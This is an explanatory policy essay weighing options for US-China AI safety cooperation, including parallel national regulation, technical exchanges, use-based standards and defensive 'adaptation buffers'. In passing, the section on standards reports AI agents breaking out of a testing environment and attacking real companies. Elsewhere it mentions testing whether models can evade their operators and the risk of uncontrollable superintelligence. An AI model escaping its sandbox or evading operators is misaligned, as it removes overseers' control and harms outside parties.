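Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doesn't think the United States and China can make a binding deal now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he recommends "AI safety in parallel". Each country would regulate its own developers, whatever the other did, because it considered this essential to its own security. Officials would meet to share methods, such as tests for whether a model can design a pathogen or evade its operators, and to learn how the other side handles each risk.

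Sharing safety methods can help a rival build better AI, so Sheehan suggests weighing how much a method improves safety against how much it improves capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. He also thinks talks can be informative without trust. American officials needn't believe a Chinese counterpart who says his government takes a risk seriously, but after enough technical discussion they should be able to tell whether that government has thought about the problem.

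This approach could prevent accidents caused by ignorance or haste, and it needs only two governments. Their countries have about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, so rules in both would cover most frontier developers. Domestic rules also look feasible. Sheehan points out that for several years China has made its companies register and test models without dramatically slowing the companies down.

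Sheehan's approach can't make a country take precautions that mostly benefit others. Suppose a safety rule costs a country 30 units and reduces the expected harm from a disaster by 20 at home and 20 in the rival country. Neither country would adopt the rule alone, because the cost would exceed the benefit at home. If both adopted it, each would avoid 40 units of harm at a cost of 30. They would need a bargain to do that, and Sheehan's approach deliberately does without one.

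Talks might still help in this example if much of the cost of 30 came from a fear of falling behind. A country that learned its rival was taking similar precautions might lower its estimate of the cost below 20, and it would then adopt the rule in its own interest. Sheehan makes a similar point when he says that a lack of information leads each side to assume the worst. But talks would help this way only with a government that wants to be careful and fears being the only one, not with one that intends to win. Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough, and he treats binding agreements as a possible bonus.

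### An exchange between experts

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, adopt Sheehan's idea of parallel action but expect even less from the talks. They want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and exchange information on a few technical problems: AI that helps with cyberattacks, AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure. Their proposal includes no treaty and no attempt to agree on norms.

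Their practical reason for keeping the list short is that when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent mostly diplomats, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The American side may now have a different difficulty, which is funding. According to the Associated Press, the American government's testing centre has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

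MacCarthy and Schonander's example of what such talks might produce is the 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden both said humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader made his policy depend on the other's. The November understanding on military AI seems to be of the same kind, so governments are already doing roughly what Brookings recommended.

An exchange of this sort could help both countries find dangerous abilities before a model is released, even if nobody else takes part, but it would do very little to stop dangerous models from spreading. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to exclude export controls and any pressure on China to restrict open-source models. They have good tactical reasons, since either subject could end the dialogue, and the Trump administration encourages open models too. But if the aim is still to keep dangerous models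 away from terrorists, as Bessent said in May, the talks would leave out the most obvious way for terrorists to get one, which is to download an open model. MacCarthy and Schonander do want to discuss better safeguards for open models, but users can remove such safeguards, and nobody has solved that problem.

### Standards for how people use AI

The AI Frontiers commentary against nuclear analogies proposes international standards for the use of AI instead, arguing that AI is more like electricity than a bomb. Civil aviation shows how such standards can work. Governments agree on safety rules through a UN agency, and a country can refuse entry to airlines from countries that don't apply them. Hospitals, banks and armies could have their own AI standards in the same way.

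Standards of this kind work well for ordinary risks even when some countries reject them. If Brazil required AI systems for diagnosing cancer to pass an agreed test, its patients would be safer whether or not Russia accepted the test. Companies would want to meet the standard so they could sell in Brazil. The standards also leave poorer countries free to build whatever they can afford, so the fairness objection mostly no longer applies.

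Criminals would ignore the standards, though, and some dangers arise before a model has any users. In the summer of 2026, according to Mondaq, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked real companies. No rule about hospitals or banks would have applied to the agents. Governments could extend the standards to testing and training, but they would then be regulating development and would face the same questions about holdouts and inspection that a treaty raises.

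### Preparing for AI that spreads

Some opponents of non-proliferation would accept that dangerous abilities will reach almost everyone, and would focus on defence instead. A new ability usually appears first in an expensive model that one or two companies control, and cheaper models with the same ability follow. Helen Toner, an Australian AI policy researcher, argued in 2025 that governments should use the time in between, which she called an "adaptation buffer", to prepare.

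Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos is an example. In April 2026, the company announced that the model had found previously unknown software flaws, and withheld it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. By July, the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, defenders have roughly that long before anyone can download a similar model.

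Four months is long enough to fix a known flaw in a web browser but much too short for a large government department to replace its old computers. Burnham said in November that attackers had used AI tools against Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which took some services offline. According to IBTimes UK, he added that Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

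Defence has a great advantage over a treaty because it doesn't depend on who signs. A bank that has fixed its software is safer from both North Korean hackers and local amateurs. With good defences, it also matters less if inspectors miss something. But building protection against biological attacks takes far longer than updating software. Governments would need to stockpile masks, improve ventilation and develop vaccines faster, all before they knew which pathogen to expect.

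Defence also works better when AI spreads slowly. Project Glasswing gave its members a head start only because Anthropic kept the model's weights private, and chip controls or limits on open releases could give everyone more time to prepare. So a government that thinks the spread of AI is inevitable still has reason to delay it. But the head start from Glasswing went to only one side, since no Chinese institution took part and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

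Repairing software would probably achieve little against a superintelligence that nobody could control. People who favour defence mostly expect AI to improve gradually enough for defenders to use each generation of models to protect against the dangers of the next. MIRI expects that at some point the next generation will be too capable for this to work. Nobody can safely test which side is right, so they are unlikely to settle the disagreement before governments have to choose.
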